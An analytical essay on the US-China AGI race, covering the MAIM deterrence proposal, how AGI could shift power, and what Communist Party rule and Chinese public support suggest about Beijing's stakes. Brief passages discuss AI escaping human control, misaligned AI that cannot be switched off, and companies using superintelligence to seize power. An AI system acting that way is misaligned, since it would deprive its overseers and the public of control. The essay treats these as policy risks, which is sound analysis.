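# What Chinese and American leaders each stand to lose from a rival's AGI

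## Background: a rival's AGI and threats to stop it

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that matches or exceeds human performance across most cognitive tasks. Companies in the United States and China lead the effort to build it, and scholars of war and diplomacy have begun to ask what either country would do if the other seemed about to succeed first. Perry World House, an institute at the University of Pennsylvania, and the research organization RAND commissioned a set of papers on the problem, *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (2025), because they expected the race to intensify as AGI came closer. Some strategists expect whichever country is behind to sabotage its rival's project and, in the extreme, to bomb its rival's data centers.

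Acting on a threat to stop a rival's AGI could start a war between two nuclear powers. There is reason to suspect that Beijing and Washington would disagree about whether stopping the other's AGI is worth that risk. China's leaders govern through a Communist Party that does not have to win national elections against rivals, so a shock that broke the Party's hold on power would take nearly everything from them at once. American presidents leave office on a schedule, and for them a Chinese AGI would threaten the country's position as the strongest state, along with the alliances and technological lead that go with it.

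### Terms

AGI has no settled definition. *Europe and the Geopolitics of AGI* (Negele, Juijn and colleagues, 2025) defines it as systems that match or exceed humans at most economically useful cognitive work, and notes that some researchers avoid the term or prefer "transformative AI." The definition above is similar but doesn't require the work to be economically useful.

Superintelligence is a stronger notion than AGI, meaning AI that far exceeds human ability in nearly all cognitive tasks. Adam Segal, in *The AI Balance of Power*, written for the Council on Foreign Relations, explains that it could arrive within three to five years if models keep improving predictably with more data and computing power. Many leaders of the top AI companies believe this improvement will continue, but other researchers are more skeptical. Much of the writing on deterrence and AI is about superintelligence,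 and its conclusions do not automatically apply to AGI. A million copies of software that does the work of a good engineer would be an enormous economic asset, but they might not be able to find every submarine in the Pacific.

AGI could lead to superintelligence by automating AI research. In *Superintelligence Strategy*, Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) imagine an AI that does world-class AI research at 100 times human speed, and then 10,000 copies of it. Even if the copies together sped up progress only tenfold, a decade of AI development would fit into a year. They call this an intelligence recursion. Leaders will see a rival's AGI as the last step before superintelligence if they accept this argument, and as a very good workforce if they don't.

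A leader's stake is how much more that leader loses if the rival's project succeeds than if it is stopped. This excludes losses that would happen either way. For example, if American companies automate American office work, stopping a Chinese project would not bring those jobs back, so they are not part of American leaders' stake in the project.

A preventive attack aims to stop a rival from becoming stronger later, whereas pre-emption forestalls an attack already under way. Hendrycks and colleagues cite two nuclear precedents for prevention. Bertrand Russell, ordinarily a pacifist, proposed preventive nuclear strikes on the Soviet Union. In the early 1960s, the United States seriously considered crippling China's nuclear program but held back, and China tested its first bomb in 1964.

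The philosopher Nick Bostrom introduced the last term, decisive strategic advantage, in 2014 for a lead big enough to allow "complete world domination." *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?* starts from this definition. More exactly, the term means enough superiority to impose one's will on every rival, including nuclear-armed ones, and to keep that position. Including nuclear-armed rivals sets a high bar, because a country that can still destroy its rival's cities has bargaining power, however far behind it is in everything else.

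### Where the two countries stand

In 2026 the United States leads China by months in the quality of its AI models and by a much wider margin in computing power. The research group Epoch AI combines many tests into one index of capability. On that index, every frontier model from 2023 to about the end of 2025 was American, and Chinese models trailed by an average of seven months, with a range of four to 14. Newer evidence suggests a similar gap, though it is indirect because it compares open models with closed ones. Epoch AI calculates that the best open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, have trailed closed ones by an average of four months since January 2026. A Chinese open-weight model, Kimi K3, came close to the top in July, ranking third on an independent index behind two American models, as the commentator scaling01 (2026) reported in *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up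 to the US Frontier?*.

Some measures make the race look even closer. Stanford University's AI Index for 2026 put the performance gap between the best American and Chinese models at 2.7 percent, according to Caixin Global's *US and China Reach Near Parity in AI Model Performance* (2026). This is consistent with Epoch's figures, because a small difference in scores can still take the follower several months to make up.

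Computing power, or compute, is less evenly shared. As of May 2025, the United States had about 75 percent of the world's AI computing-cluster performance and China had 15 percent, by Segal's figures. Anthropic's *2028* (2026) cites an analysis in which Huawei, China's leading maker of AI chips, produces 4 percent as much computing power as the American firm Nvidia in 2026 and 2 percent in 2027. Anthropic, an American AI company, campaigns for tighter limits on chip sales to China and so has an interest in these numbers, but Segal's figures also show a large American lead. The imbalance would still matter after AGI is built, because the number of chips a country has limits how many copies of an AGI it can run.

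### Mutual assured AI malfunction

The best-known proposal for handling the race is mutual assured AI malfunction, or MAIM. It comes from *Superintelligence Strategy*, a paper by Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, a research nonprofit; Eric Schmidt, a former chief executive of Google; and Alexandr Wang, who founded the data company Scale AI. The name echoes mutual assured destruction, the Cold War condition in which either superpower would have brought about its own ruin by attacking the other.

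Hendrycks and colleagues argue that a state racing for superintelligence threatens the survival of other states whether or not it keeps control of what it builds. If it loses control, the AI endangers everyone. If it keeps control and the AI is powerful, it can do as it likes with its rivals. Because "superpowers will not accept a large disadvantage in AI capabilities," Hendrycks and colleagues conclude that rivals will disable the project before it is complete. Any state that understands this has good reason not to make a bid for dominance.

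The methods range from covert to violent. Spies read the staff's messages to learn what to target. Insiders or hackers then degrade a training run so that the finished model performs poorly and nobody can be sure why. If that fails, a state can launch an overt cyberattack on the data center's cooling or power supply. The next step is a missile strike, which the three consider probably unnecessary. The most extreme steps are wider hostilities and threats against targets unrelated to AI.

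Hendrycks and colleagues hold that Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM) already describes the situation between AI superpowers, because AI projects are fairly easy to sabotage and hard to protect. No one can currently defend an above-ground data center against hypersonic missiles. Burying one would take three to five times as long as ordinary construction and cost several hundred billion dollars, and hackers and disloyal staff could still sabotage it. To keep the standoff stable, they want states to tell each other which actions would bring which response, build data centers far from cities, and agree to inspections so that nobody attacks a facility that is only running a chatbot.

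The comparison with nuclear deterrence is looser than the name suggests. Nuclear retaliation responds to an attack, while an attack on an AI project would be preventive, in the terms used above. It would be made in peacetime against a country that had attacked nobody, and the attacker would then face whatever that country did in response.

Their main example is a crash program by the American government to build superintelligence, which the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission, a body that advises Congress, has proposed. They expect that China would not wait to receive Washington's terms or tolerate the risk of the Americans losing control of the AI. In one branch of their chart of outcomes, the American project outpaces China and stays under control, but produces neither superintelligence nor a new superweapon. Global power hardly shifts, yet Beijing still condemns the project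 as a severe escalation.

A threat deters only as far as its target believes the other side would carry it out. To be credible, it needs both means and a reason. The means are the ability to find the rival's project, reach it and set it back far enough to matter. The reason is a loss from the rival's success large enough to outweigh possible retaliation. Strategists dispute whether anyone should believe MAIM threats. Chinese and American leaders differ mainly in their reasons, and the MAIM argument is underdeveloped on this point. Hendrycks and colleagues give both superpowers the same reason, survival, without separating the survival of a state from that of a regime, a leader's rule or a population, any of which can end while the others continue.

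### Five ways AGI could shift power

What a leader would lose depends on what AGI would do for the country that has it. Jacob Stokes of the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, offers a framework in *Superpowers and AGI* (2026). He assumes that AGI either exists or is imminent and names five mechanisms by which it could move power between Washington and Beijing:

1. faster economic growth and higher output
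2. a firmer hold on the information that circulates around the world
3. new kinds of military power
4. AI that escapes human control, or proves misaligned, on a large scale
5. political consequences that follow from AGI

Stokes advises Washington to rehearse when and how it might intervene against a Chinese AGI, but he does not think that building AGI first would automatically bring dominance. The country that has it must still apply it to specific, valuable tasks at a cost that compares well with the alternatives. He acknowledges that turning capability into power could sometimes prove unworkable.

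An AI that can do most cognitive work lets capital substitute for labor, so a country's effective workforce comes to depend on how good its AI is and how many chips it has to run it. Researchers at RAND modeled two economies, a leader and a follower in AGI, that differ in their technology, how heavily they use it, and their hardware. These gaps reinforce one another. Better technology spreads more widely, wide use teaches the leader how to improve it, and the gains pay for more hardware. The versions of the model they ran differ in how quickly investment can grow and how tightly hardware limits use.

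However, a country can lead in AI models without leading in their use. Anthropic is confident in American models, but it warns that China could make up for weaker AI by building it into its economy and security services faster and by selling it cheaply abroad.

On information, Stokes wants Washington to limit the reach of authoritarian digital infrastructure and to offer other countries AGI that is compatible with democracy. Stokes seems concerned about whose systems the rest of the world relies on. Perry World House's *The Path of Most Resistance* also treats information as the channel through which AGI could change international security most acutely, but it considers different dangers, including the spread of instructions for making weapons and new cyberattacks on infrastructure. The paper also argues that AGI is not a weapon in itself and could produce a strategic surprise only if a military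 had built it into its forces and its uses were plain to see.

Military capabilities matter most to the MAIM argument. Hendrycks and colleagues divide possible superweapons by their effect on nuclear deterrence. A cyberweapon that suddenly destroyed a country's critical infrastructure, or a new generation of drones, would give its owner "subnuclear dominance," the power to subdue opponents who could still retaliate with nuclear weapons. Other inventions would undermine opponents' ability to retaliate. Sensors might make the ocean transparent and expose missile submarines, AI might locate every mobile launcher on land, and missile defenses might stop any remaining missiles. A state with these capabilities would hold what Hendrycks and colleagues call a "strategic monopoly."

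The political scientist Alex Weisiger doubts that AGI would change war so much. In Perry World House's *International Security and Artificial General Intelligence*, he argues that AGI could make better or faster decisions than people, but that existing political and military realities limit the value of either advantage. He concludes that preventive war over AGI should be unlikely to the extent that policymakers agree. But leaders act on what they believe a rival's AGI could do, so even a false belief can give them a reason to attack.

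If people lose control of an AI, nobody can turn its capabilities into power. A misaligned AI pursues aims its makers did not intend, and at a large enough scale they could no longer correct it or switch it off. Hendrycks and colleagues describe three routes to this loss of control. Governments and companies could come to depend on AI until people no longer really decide anything, somebody could release a dangerous system on purpose, or automated research could outrun its safeguards. They also explain why a government might knowingly run the risk. Before the first atomic test, the physicist Arthur Compton set the acceptable chance of igniting the atmosphere at three in a million. Hendrycks and colleagues fear that officials in an AI race could tolerate a chance of disaster above 10 percent if the alternative was to fall behind.

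Political effects are the least clearly defined item on the list. Stokes recommends programs to cushion AGI's impact on society so that cohesion does not deteriorate at home or abroad. Segal warns that companies with superintelligence could launch cyberattacks, wield political influence or even build weapons to seize power, which would be a problem for the winner's own government before it was a problem for a foreign one. The other side's stake includes only disruption that crosses the border and that stopping the rival's project would have prevented.

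### Four cases

These mechanisms could have small or very large effects, and a leader's losses would vary accordingly. Each of the four cases below assumes an outcome and considers what a Chinese or an American leader would lose. The cases leave aside how likely each outcome is. They also assume the leader knows more than a real one would. Stokes points out that AGI's arrival may be neither a discrete event nor an observable one.

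| Case | What the rival gets | Where that leaves the other country |
|---|---|---|
| A. Short lead | AGI some months early | It builds its own AGI soon afterward |
| B. Lasting lead | A durable economic and technological lead | It stays behind, but its nuclear forces can still retaliate |
| C. Decisive strategic advantage | The power to impose its will on every rival, and to keep it | It cannot resist, even with nuclear weapons |
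| D. Loss of control | An AI that it no longer commands | It suffers harm, and so does the rival |

In Case A, the present gap between the two countries carries forward to AGI, and its effects stay small. If AGI made research ten times faster, a seven-month head start would be worth nearly six years of progress at the old pace by the time the follower arrived. Case A requires that this not happen, or that the follower catch up before it matters. In Case B, the lead does not close. Anthropic hopes that tighter export controls could "lock in" an American lead of 12 to 24 months, which would belong to Case B if it lasted and to Case A otherwise.

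Nuclear deterrence separates Case B from Case C. As the Foundation for American Innovation, another Washington think tank, explains in *An AI Capabilities Gap Can Endanger Nuclear Deterrence* (2026), deterrence rests on each side having weapons that would survive the other's first strike. Military planners have long considered a counterforce attack, which aims to cripple those weapons before the other side can use them. What Hendrycks and colleagues call subnuclear dominance is therefore an extreme form of Case B, and what they call strategic monopoly is Case C.

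A country might also reach Case C peacefully. *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?* explores whether the leader in AI could gain a decisive strategic advantage through economic growth alone, without aggression or breaches of international norms. The essay deliberately sets aside whether other countries would use force to prevent this. Under the definitions above, even a country that had far outgrown the rest would remain in Case B as long as its rival could still credibly threaten nuclear retaliation.

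Case D differs from the rest because the rival gains nothing. Its leaders lose control of the system along with everyone else, so the two governments share an interest in avoiding the outcome. As with any other stake, leaders still have to ask what stopping the rival's project would save. If the threatened country is running a similar project with similar safeguards, an attack removes one source of the danger and leaves the other in place.

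## Assessing the danger to Communist Party rule

Chinese leaders seldom say in public what they would lose from an American AGI, so it is better to start with what they want to protect in general and whether Party rule comes first. Official wording is good evidence of their priorities because the Party repeats set phrases for years and tends to change them deliberately. It is weaker evidence of what leaders would do in a crisis.

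### What the Party ranks first

In July 2009 Dai Bingguo, the senior official responsible for foreign policy, defined China's "core interests" at a meeting with American officials. According to the translation in Michael Swaine's *China's Assertive Behavior*, Dai put the basic state system and national security first, then sovereignty and territorial integrity, then stable economic and social development. In *Adhere to the Path of Peaceful Development*, Dai (2010) more bluntly described the first item as China's political system and stability, "namely the leadership of the Communist Party of China," though he called the list his personal understanding.

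The government's 2011 white paper on peaceful development orders China's core interests differently. Its six entries start with state sovereignty, and the political system comes fifth, in the same entry as social stability (Feng, 2014, *What Are China's Core Interests?*). Later texts on national security use still other terms.

| Text | What comes first | Where Party rule comes |
|---|---|---|
| Dai's statement, 2009 | Basic state system and national security | First |
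| Dai's essay, 2010 | Party leadership and the socialist system | First |
| White paper on peaceful development, 2011 | State sovereignty | Fifth of six |
| Overall national security outlook, 2014 | The people's security, as the "purpose" | Second, as the "root" |
| National Security Law, 2015 | State power (Article 2) | First in Article 2; the "root" in Article 3 |
| White paper on national security, 2025 | The people's security, as the "purpose" | Second, as the "root" |

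These lists can't establish that Party rule ranks above Taiwan. Party rule fell from first to fifth within a year and later moved back up, more likely because the texts had different purposes than because leaders' priorities changed. Beijing uses lists of core interests to tell foreign governments what to respect, and Swaine thinks worry about Taiwan probably prompted it to promote the term. *People's Daily*, the Party's newspaper, applied the term to China's foreign policy in one article in 2001 and in 325 in 2010. Even after Dai's definition, officials kept stressing sovereignty and territory and rarely mentioned the political system as a core interest. The core interests they linked to the possible use of force were usually territorial. Zeng, Xiao and Breslin consider it an open question which interests really are China's bottom line.

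The overall national security outlook, which Xi Jinping introduced in April 2014, is better evidence because it sets out what Chinese officials are to protect. Its purpose is the people's security, and its root is political security, the official term for the safety of Party leadership and the socialist system.

Ten years later, Chen Yixin, the minister of state security, spelled out the ranking in *Fully Implement the Overall National Security Outlook*. He calls political security the highest form of national security and divides it into the security of state power, of the system and of ideology. "Highest" appears in the Chinese text but not in the English translation published beside it. He also repeats Xi's claim that the people's security and political security form a unity. On that view the two can never conflict, so the Party gives nothing up by naming the people first.

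The 2015 law made this doctrine binding. In DigiChina's translation, *National Security Law of the People's Republic of China* (2015), Article 1 lists defending the "people's democratic dictatorship regime" and the socialist system before protecting the interests of the people. Article 2 defines national security as the relative absence of danger to a list of things, starting with what the Hong Kong government translates as "state power." The Chinese word, *zhengquan*, also means "regime." Sovereignty, unity and territory come next, followed by welfare and development. Article 3 repeats the 2014 formula.

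*Chinese law broadens national security to include internet, space, domestic 'threats'* quotes Zheng Shuna, a member of the legislature's standing committee, who spoke to reporters when the law passed. She said China was under external pressure to defend its sovereignty, security and development interests, and internal pressure to defend its political security and social stability. This division fits the table fairly well, except that Dai named the political system first when speaking to a foreign audience.

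The May 2025 white paper, *China's National Security in the New Era*, keeps the 2014 formula, so the security texts have given political security the same rank for more than a decade. The exception, the 2011 paper, was about foreign policy. It is reasonable to conclude that China's leaders put Party rule first, but this does not show whether a foreign AGI would endanger it.

### Xi's lesson from the Soviet collapse

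Xi's reading of Soviet history helps explain why the Party worries about its rule even without a threat of invasion. In January 2013, two months after becoming Party leader, he asked new members of the Central Committee: "Why did the Soviet Union disintegrate? Why did the Soviet Communist Party collapse?" He told them that an important reason was a fierce struggle over ideology. He said that people had rejected all of Soviet history, including Lenin and Stalin, which confused everyone's thinking, that Party organizations had almost stopped functioning, and that the army no longer answered to the Party. *Qiushi*, the Party's main theory journal, published these remarks in 2019.

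The Soviet Union's tens of thousands of nuclear warheads could deter an American attack, but they couldn't keep the Communist Party in power. In Case B, the United States has a lasting lead but China can still retaliate with nuclear weapons. A Chinese leader who accepts Xi's account of the Soviet party's fall would not feel safe in this case, because the regime could fall even if the state survived.

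Xi had a political reason to explain the Soviet collapse this way, since he wanted more discipline and belief from the officials he was addressing. Historians also give weight to the failing Soviet economy and to nationalism in the republics. But Xi's version is what matters for estimating his fears, and it is consistent with the policy that followed. *Counter-Espionage and State Security* (Greitens 2025) finds that, in his approach to security, Xi pays particular attention to foreign subversion and infiltration as causes of instability inside China.

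### AI in the state security minister's warnings

Chen Yixin has written more directly than most senior officials about how AI could affect Communist Party rule. He was a senior aide to Xi in Zhejiang province in the 2000s, according to Greitens, and his ministry handles counterintelligence, foreign intelligence and political security. His views probably carry weight with Xi.

The minister's views also reflect his job. The government created the Ministry of State Security in 1983, partly because it expected more foreign infiltration as China opened up, so its minister has good reason to rank subversion highly. The ministry's public message also sometimes differs from that of the rest of the government. Greitens describes how it warned the public about spying by foreign consultancies while Premier Li Qiang was telling a business forum that China was open to the world.

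In an April article for *Qiushi*, Chen (2026) calls for struggles against six external threats: subversion, hegemonism, separatism, terrorism, espionage and blockades. The list starts with subversion and doesn't include technological rivalry as a separate threat. Trivium China's *China's spy chief lays out threat landscape* (2026) lists the great-power technology contest sixth, in place of blockades. This interpretation is plausible because Chinese officials often describe export controls as a technology blockade, but it isn't Chen's wording.

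Chen discusses the threats in detail in a different order. He starts with hegemonic powers, then covers Taiwan, terrorism, competition for minerals and energy, and espionage. Subversion comes near the end. He writes that foreign anti-China forces have never relaxed their efforts to westernize and divide China, and that they target Party leadership and the socialist system. He then turns to technology, over which he says the great powers are now in "close-quarters combat."

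Chen writes about AI in that passage mainly in terms of competition and war. He is struck by its use in the conflict between the United States, Israel and Iran, where it helped combine intelligence, identify targets and support decisions. He also mentions "cognitive" shaping, which is the closest he comes there to connecting AI with subversion.

He made the connection explicit in September, in an essay for the magazine of the Cyberspace Administration, China's internet regulator. It sets out six risks. The finance site 金融界 carried the Chinese wording in 金融界's *中国国家安全部部长：人工智能发展带来六大风险挑战* (2026), whose title translates as "China's minister of state security: AI development brings six major risks and challenges." In Chen's order, they are:

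1. **Political security.** Hostile forces use deepfakes, generated text and automated accounts to spread political rumors and stir up antagonism cheaply.
2. **Cyberattacks.** AI finds software flaws and chains attacks together automatically, which puts critical infrastructure at risk.
3. **Espionage.** Foreign agencies gather data with AI tools, and Chinese users leak more by putting sensitive material into foreign products.
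4. **Technology monopoly.** Countries with an advantage in AI restrict exports, control standards and keep their systems closed.
5. **Social governance.** Opaque algorithms, poisoned data and automated decisions cause problems that existing law can't handle.
6. **Warfare.** Whoever has the algorithms for more precise sensing, judgment and strikes gains the initiative.

Chen uses his strongest language for the first risk, writing that hostile use of generative AI "poses a direct threat to China's political, institutional and ideological security," as translated in China Daily's *Minister calls for AI risk control system* (2026). These three kinds of security closely resemble the three parts of political security in his 2024 article. *China intelligence chief warns AI could threaten political stability* (2026), a Bloomberg story published by Business Standard, calls Chen's essay one of the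 clearest accounts so far of how China assesses AI's dangers.

However, the first risk depends very little on the United States being ahead. Chen is writing about AI that already exists, and anyone can produce political rumors with a downloadable model, including a Chinese one. If China disabled an American AGI project, the deepfakes would continue. Most of this threat therefore shouldn't be counted in Chinese leaders' stake in the project.

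The second and fourth risks relate more directly to the American lead. Chen cites two American models, Anthropic's Claude Mythos and OpenAI's GPT-5.5-Cyber, as signs that cyber conflict has entered a new stage, and his complaint about monopoly is plainly about American export controls. These passages are better evidence that Beijing fears a rival's lead, though Chen doesn't mention the Party losing power in either.

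Chen's remedy is also more AI. He calls it a strategic industry and quotes Xi's instruction to keep the initiative in developing and governing it (*2026*, translated by Cowhig, 2026). Beijing issued such warnings while dismissing American calls to slow development (Rao, 2026, *Beijing issues AI warnings but rejects US calls to slow development*).

### How a foreign lead could reach the Party

Together, these warnings suggest three ways a foreign lead in AI could threaten the Party's hold on power. None of the warnings is specifically about AGI, so applying them to AGI is an inference.

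The first route is information: a foreign AGI could write political messages tailored to each reader, in any quantity, and help the messages get past the censors. The second is cyber operations, which could shut down infrastructure or expose secrets that embarrass the leadership. The third is coercion. Chen already accuses some countries of "extreme pressure" and "coercive diplomacy," and a country far ahead in AI could demand more, including, in Case C, that the Party give up power.

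The information route is the best documented, because China has already faced a smaller version of the problem. Zeng (2025), in *ChatGPT as a security threat*, examined China's first reactions to OpenAI's chatbot and found anxiety about losing ground in technology and strategic competition, and about ideological and regime security. The government responded by regulating generative AI to protect stability at home while building up China's own capabilities. The success of the Chinese company DeepSeek then alarmed the United States. Zeng describes this as a security dilemma, in which each side treats the other's progress as a threat.

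Zeng's study supports the claim that foreign AI can look like a danger to the regime as well as to China's competitive position. It also gives a reason not to assume that this fear would lead Beijing to sabotage, since neither of Beijing's responses required it to stop OpenAI. It dealt with the ideological danger through domestic rules, including those that took effect in August 2023, which prohibit generated content that incites people to subvert state power or overthrow the socialist system. It dealt with the competitive danger by trying to catch up. These responses might not be enough against an AGI that could break into Chinese networks, because it would be harder to keep out than a chatbot.

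### AI as an aid to Party control

AI also helps the Party stay in power. Weber (2025) argues in *China's AI-Powered Surveillance State* that AI surveillance can reduce the Party's reliance on human police officers. Cowhig explains that the official "AI Plus" program, which aims to spread AI through the whole economy, also covers public safety and law enforcement.

Xi's account of the Soviet collapse is partly about people who no longer did what the Party needed. Software that monitors crowds has no ideological loyalty to lose, but the Party would still need loyal people to run it and act on its findings. Weber himself doubts that the technology can make the Party safe. He argues that people remain inventive and unpredictable, especially when officials' blunders cause economic or personal distress.

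China would keep most of these tools if the United States built AGI first. In Case A, it would soon have its own AGI, which it could also use for surveillance. A short American lead might therefore do little to weaken the Party's control at home. The Party would lose more if the lead lasted and American systems could defeat Chinese surveillance and censorship.

China's own AGI could weaken the Party too, although the worries here are narrower. Chen writes that AI is outrunning China's laws and that automated decisions make it hard to say who is responsible. Xi wants AI to remain under human control at all times, according to Xinhua's *强化风险意识 确保安全可控* (2026). A Chinese company with an AGI would have a source of power that the Party had not created and might not fully understand. Segal's warning that companies could use superintelligence to seize power applies to Chinese companies as well as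 American ones. If Chinese leaders believe that AGI threatens the Party wherever it comes from, they would have less reason to risk a war to stop the American project, because stopping it would remove only part of the danger.

### When "security" does not mean overthrow

Official mentions of "security" are often misread as signs that the Party fears for its survival, partly because the Chinese word *anquan* means both "safety" and "security." For example, the title of the Xinhua commentary translates roughly as "Strengthen awareness of risk, ensure safety and controllability," where *anquan* mostly refers to AI that works reliably and stays under control. Xi used "national security" in the same speech to criticize other countries for, in his view, stretching the idea too far in AI.

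钛媒体's *中央网信办：当前人工智能领域主要面临5方面安全风险挑战* (2026) reports that Wang Lihong, an official at the Cyberspace Administration, listed five *anquan* risks from AI on September 1, 2026: unreliable output, extreme loss of control, fast-changing applications, misuse that disrupts social order and ethics, and technological hegemony. None of these is the overthrow of the Party, so counting all five as threats to regime security would badly overstate the Party's fear of losing power.

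Even "national security" is too broad to show that an official means a threat to Party rule, because the 2015 law extends it to welfare and economic development. "Political security," "regime security," "system security" and "ideological security" are stronger evidence. It also helps if the official names an enemy and a target, as Chen does in April when he writes of anti-China forces targeting Party leadership and the socialist system. Wang's list, as reported, names no enemy or target.

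Commentators can also understate a concern about Party rule. In *AI Armageddon looks different from China* (The Straits Times, 2026), Catherine Thorbecke writes that the top concern in Chen's September essay is social stability, but Chen's own heading for that risk is political security, and social governance comes fifth. "Social stability" is the hardest phrase to classify because it can refer to anything from street crime to revolution, and the 2011 white paper put it in the same entry as the political system. It is safer to assume the milder meaning unless the official mentions someone trying to bring down the Party.

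## Assessing the danger to China's growth, public order and national rejuvenation

An American AGI could also weaken the Communist Party even if no one tried to bring it down. If China's economy suffered, or the country seemed to have fallen behind for good, people might decide that the Party was no longer delivering on its promises. How much China's leaders would lose this way depends on how much their rule relies on delivering results.

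### Performance legitimacy

The sociologist Zhao Dingxin, most recently in *Politics of Legitimacy* (2026), distinguishes three grounds on which people accept a government, though real states mix all three. Ideological legitimacy rests on values people share with the government, procedural legitimacy on the way it came to power, usually an election, and performance legitimacy on what it delivers.

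Zhao applied this scheme to China in his 2012 essay *當今中國會不會發生革命？* ("Will a revolution happen in China today?"). He argued that few Chinese people still believed in communism and that the country's leaders had not come to power through a procedure most people accepted. That left the Party relying mainly, and perhaps only, on its performance for support.

Zhao considers this a shaky basis for any government, because no country can grow fast forever and each success raises people's expectations. Elections offer some protection because they separate the government of the day from the political system. Zhao's example is Watergate, which ended Richard Nixon's presidency but left the American system intact. An American president can lose the next election because of a recession, whereas in China, on Zhao's account, a comparable failure could turn people against the system itself. The same economic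 loss could therefore matter more to a leader in Beijing than to one in Washington.

Zhao still didn't think a revolution was close. The economy was growing quickly, ethnic minorities made up only a small share of the population, and American politics had lost its appeal for many Chinese intellectuals, who were also richer and more divided than in the 1980s. Scattered local protests relieved pressure, and top leaders stepped down after two five-year terms. Since then, growth has slowed, and Xi Jinping has abolished the limit on presidential terms. An American AGI could conceivably remove another of Zhao's reasons by making the American system look attractive again.

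A government whose legitimacy depends on results can also be quicker to correct its mistakes. *Performance Legitimacy, State Autonomy and China's Economic Miracle* attributes much of China's growth to this pressure to drop failing policies quickly, combined with enough state autonomy to do so.

### Law and nationalism as substitutes for growth

Other sources of legitimacy might replace growth. An article in Foreign Affairs (2023) argues that China's rulers can no longer safely rely on the economy for support and are turning to law instead. A researcher whom Lee interviewed in *Xi Jinping's search for legitimacy* said that the Chinese government gains legitimacy by enforcing its written rules, even if nothing restrains its top leaders. Zhao would probably give this less weight, because he treats public order as a minimum that every government must provide and uses "performance legitimacy"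 for what leaders achieve beyond it.

Nationalism is another possible source of the Party's support. *中国的政治秩序* (2014), an article on whether China's political order is resilient or decaying, attributes the Party's endurance mainly to repression and its ability to stir up nationalism. Zhao agrees that nationalism can win support but considers it another kind of performance, and a dangerous one, because a government that keeps playing up international crises makes its region more hostile and produces extreme nationalists at home who push it toward war.

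The Party has also ruled without prosperity before. RAND researchers point out that China under Mao Zedong was poor and devastated, yet the Party had remarkably strong legitimacy because of Mao's charisma and the appeal of communism. Xi can't easily repeat this if Zhao is right that the ideology has lost its appeal.

### What surveys reveal about support for the Party

The longest independent series of surveys on Chinese citizens' satisfaction with government comes from Harvard's Ash Center. *Understanding CCP Resilience* (Cunningham, Saich and Turiel, 2020) covers eight waves between 2003 and 2016, with more than 31,000 face-to-face interviews in cities and villages. People rated four levels of government from 1 (very dissatisfied) to 4 (very satisfied). The share who were fairly or very satisfied with the central government rose from 86.1 percent in 2003 to 93.1 percent in 2016. For township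 governments, the lowest level, it rose from 43.6 to 70.2 percent.

Satisfaction rose most among poorer people and in inland regions, which the government had targeted with new spending. Health insurance covered 43 percent of the population in 2006 and 95 percent in 2011. People were also more satisfied where local governments spent a larger share of their budgets on education, health and welfare, where roads were better, and where the gap between urban and rural incomes was smaller. Harvard Kennedy School's *Understanding CCP Resilience*, a summary of the report, concludes that satisfaction follows material well-being and could therefore fall if growth slows.

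This fits Zhao's theory, with two qualifications. China's annual growth fell from about 10 percent in 2003 to under 7 percent in 2016, and satisfaction rose anyway, so people seem to respond more to their own incomes and services than to the growth rate. When satisfaction did fall, local officials took most of the blame. Between 2009 and 2015, approval dropped by 12 points for county governments but by only three for the central government. Saich (2020), who co-wrote the report, also told a commission of the US Congress that satisfaction is not the same as legitimacy.

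Respondents may also be hiding what they think. The political scientists Erin Baggott Carter, Brett Carter and Stephen Schick tested this with list experiments in June and November 2020, each with about 2,000 people online, chosen to match the census by age, gender, income and province. One randomly chosen group saw three harmless statements, and another saw the same three plus a sensitive one, such as "I support Comrade Xi Jinping's leadership." Everyone reported only how many statements they agreed with, so no individual revealed an opinion on the sensitive one. If the first group agreed with 1.5 statements on average and the second with 2.2, that would mean about 70 percent of people agreed with the sensitive statement.

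| Statement | Agreement when asked directly | Agreement in the list experiments |
|---|---|---|
| Supports Xi's leadership | About 95% | 65–70% |
| The government works for the people | 90–94% | About 65% |
| China's system of government is best | 85–89% | Just over 50% |

Stated support fell by roughly 25 to 35 percentage points, depending on the question. When asked directly, 8 percent of those unwilling to protest gave fear as their reason, but in the list experiments nearly 40 percent of all respondents did. The three researchers regard their estimates of support as upper limits because some people may have worried about online surveillance even with this format.

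Other experiments have found smaller gaps. *Making the List* (Nicholson and Huang, 2023) also found that people exaggerate their trust in the central government, but that a majority really does trust it. Truex reviews this research in *What We Know About Public Opinion in China* (2025) and judges that the Party has broad support, though less than it claims. He warns that most of these experiments used online samples, which overrepresent young, urban and educated people, and that he has never seen a survey that represents Tibetans or Uyghurs adequately.

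A government with 50 to 70 percent support is doing well by the standards of many democracies, but the comparison is limited because Chinese citizens can't vote their leaders out. *Political Trust in China* (Li, 2025) describes the trust people report as closer to a hope, one that doesn't bind the government. The economist Timur Kuran used "preference falsification", his term for concealing one's political views, to explain how quickly the Soviet Union declined. If many people secretly oppose a government but each believes the others support it, a visible failure can bring them into the open together. Chinese leaders can't be sure, even from surveys, how much of their support would survive such a failure.

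### What the Party has already withstood

China has had several years of economic trouble, which partly test Zhao's theory. Official growth slowed to 3 percent in 2022, and Foreign Affairs suggests the real figure was lower. The property market and local government finances were close to collapse, and the population fell for the first time in six decades. That November, people in several cities protested against Covid lockdowns, and some in Shanghai called for Xi to step down. The government lifted most of the restrictions within weeks, the kind of rapid policy change that dependence on performance is supposed to produce.

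Official growth then recovered to about 5 percent a year, but youth employment did not recover. Asia Society's *Can Beijing Contain Public Frustration over High Inequality*, part of its outlook for 2026, reports that youth unemployment is still near 20 percent and that more than 200 million people are in insecure gig work. It also reports growing anger over privilege after a series of scandals in 2025.

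*Getting Ahead in Today's China* compares three national surveys from 2023 with earlier ones from 2004, 2009 and 2014. By 2023, respondents were much more critical of inequality and more likely to blame poverty on unequal opportunities. The South China Morning Post reports that the earlier surveys were done in person and the 2023 ones online through the payment app Alipay, so some of the change could come from the method. But the shift is in the direction Zhao's theory predicts.

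More recent surveys are more favorable to the government, though the results cited here measure confidence in the economy, not support for the Party. *Chinese Public Broadly Confident in China's Economy*, by Dong, Kafura and colleagues, found general confidence in the economy between April and June 2025, despite the trade war and the property slump. The Carter Center's *Chinese Public Expects to be Treated as Equals in Trade* reports a survey of 2,506 adults that ended on January 1, 2026. In it, 49 percent expected the economy to keep growing even if high tariffs continued on both sides, though most of that group expected slow growth.

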